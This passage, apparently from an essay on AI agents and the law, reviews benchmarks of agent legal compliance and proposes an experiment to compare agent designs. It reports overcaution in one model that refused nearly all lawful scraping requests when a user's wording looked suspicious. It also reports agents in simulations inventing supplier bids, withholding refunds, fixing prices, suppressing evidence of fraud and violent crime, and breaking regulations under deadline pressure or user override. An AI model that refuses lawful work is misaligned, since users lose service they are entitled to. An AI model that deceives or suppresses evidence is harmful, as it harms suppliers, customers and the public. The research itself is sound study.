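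The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Newer models have not consistently done better in looser tests, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. In a study reported by the Harvard Gazette (2026), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School and others asked agents to maximise profits for a year without telling them whether to follow rules. Some withheld refunds and agreed prices with competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on one such test while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds.

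These simulations involve both duties that bind everyone and duties that bind only the principal. Inventing a bid to deceive a supplier could be fraud whoever does it, but a refund is normally the business's debt, not its clerk's. The agents knew they were running the business, which is the fact that debt depended on. An independent-helper agent might be following its design if it ignored a refund, but not if it invented a bid.

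*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests something closer to a general duty. It gave sixteen models the goal of maximising a company's profit, and in most instances they suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect it. Any employee who knowingly did this could be guilty of a crime, so the agents didn't need to know about any special status to see that they should refuse.

### Benchmarks of legal compliance

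*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains the tests that depend most on status. It tested seven models on six hundred requests, expanded from sixty by rewording. The requests cover data protection, scientific misconduct, copyright, competition, discrimination and consumer protection. Everyone must respect copyright, but most of the other rules bind businesses, employers or researchers. The share of runs without an illegal action ranged from 38.1% for Qwen3 14B to 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

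The models' prompts contained good information about whom they were working for. In the published example, a car insurer operating in the EU has deployed the agent to process dashcam footage. In the competition tests, the supermarket dominates its market. The models therefore had to work out which duties came with their principal's status, as an extension agent would. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant laws made almost no difference.

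Two features of the benchmark make the scores hard to interpret. Under the published prompt, the agent must be as comprehensive as possible and must not ask for permission, so it couldn't check whether a driver had consented to an analysis of his voice. Lichkovski and colleagues also concede that some actions they count as illegal could have a legal justification. In one request, the user says a driver has consented to the processing of her face, and the scoring then permits face detection. A real insurer's agent would have to decide whether to believe the user.

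In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told models what the principal's duty was, so the models did not have to work it out. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a toner supplier. In one version, the company's lawyers had added a note to the prompt saying that a state regulation now required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The duty was status-based, since the rule applied to the company because of what it was buying.

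When the note used the word "requires" and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. Mentioning an unlikely audit and a small fine cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%, apparently because the model treated the fine as the price of ignoring the rule. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. These figures understate how often the models obeyed the law, because they count buying from an uncertified supplier as noncompliance even in versions where the note described the rule as not mandatory.

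The same experiments tested claims of authority. In one condition, the note mentioned only a regulation and a small fine, and a user wrote, "I know what the regulation says, I'm making the call." GPT-OSS-120B still chose a certified supplier 67% of the time, but Qwen 3.5 Flash did so only 12% of the time. The models did not need to check who the user was, because no manager can waive a state regulation. An urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less in the same condition.

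Some of these purchases would be correct under the independent-helper design. If breaking the regulation leads only to a civil fine, a clerk who buys from the cheaper supplier on his manager's orders probably breaks no duty of his own. Okamoto and colleagues count the purchase as a failure because they judge the agent by the company's duty. This is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid fines, but scoring the agent this way presupposes the extension design.

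Contracts are harder still, because two users may have agreed to different terms. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) tested whether six models would scrape, or automatically copy, the home pages of popular websites. Of these, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, and 269 did not. Given a plain instruction to scrape, five models almost never refused when a site prohibited it, and Grok 4.2 refused for 11% of such sites.

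The models often had the relevant text and misapplied it. When the prompt included links to both documents, GPT-5.2 opened the terms 83% of the time and robots.txt every time, yet it refused only 14% of the time when a site prohibited scraping. In about 70% of their explanations for scraping a prohibited site, models relied on robots.txt and disregarded the terms. Pasting both texts into the prompt raised compliance above 70% for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

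Whether a refusal was legally required is less clear than these scores suggest. A site's terms bind people who have agreed to them, and the prompt doesn't indicate whether the user has an account or has ever seen the terms. Many sites claim that anyone who visits agrees, but courts don't always accept this. If the user hasn't agreed to the terms, an extension agent might rightly copy a page that the benchmark counts as prohibited, unless some other law forbids it.

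Imperial and colleagues also tested 180 people. With the plain instruction, participants declined to scrape 48.9% of the prohibited sites but also 38.9% of the others. They were more cautious than the models but not much better at telling the sites apart. Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished the sites far better when it was given the texts, refusing 83.6% of the prohibited sites and 8.2% of the others. But when the user told it to ignore the terms, it refused nearly everything, including 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition. An agent that reacts to suspicious wording instead of the terms can look very law-abiding on a test made up only of unlawful requests.

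*Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) avoids the problem of status by testing US copyright law, which binds everyone. It also warns that models tend to put the task ahead of the law. Such tests better measure whether models obey the law at all, because the same acts are forbidden whether an agent is designed to observe its principal's duties or only those that bind everyone.

### An experiment to compare the designs

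None of these tests changes who gives an order while keeping the order the same. To compare the designs, researchers could train or instruct three versions of one model to each follow a different design, then give them matched pairs of tasks. In one task, the finance director orders the sale after reading the bad results. In the other, a retired teacher with no connection to the company gives the order in the same words. Lawyers would decide beforehand what the principal, an ordinary helper and a professional could each lawfully do.

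The researchers should also vary how the agent could learn the facts. The finance director's job might be in the prompt, in an email signature or only in the company's public reports, and in some runs she would lie about it. Some runs would use a single agent, and others a chain in which the last agent sees only the order. Tasks involving general duties, such as a request to forge a signature, would show how often each version breaks the law for reasons unrelated to its design. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces *MAC-Bench*, a test for teams of agents that examines everything the agents do as well as the result. That would be useful here because an agent that reads a retired teacher's entire mailbox before selling her shares has intruded on her privacy, even if it then makes the right decision.

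Judging the results would also require knowing how common insiders are. Suppose, for illustration, that the extension version stops 90% of unlawful sales and wrongly refuses 20% of lawful ones, while the independent-helper version stops 40% and wrongly refuses 2%. If one order in a hundred is unlawful, then among 10,000 orders the extension version stops 90 unlawful sales and refuses 1,980 lawful ones, while the independent-helper version stops 40 and refuses 198. Each additional unlawful sale that the extension version stops would therefore come with about 36 more wrongful refusals. That might be acceptable if a refusal only meant asking the customer one more question, but not if it meant a nine-day wait.
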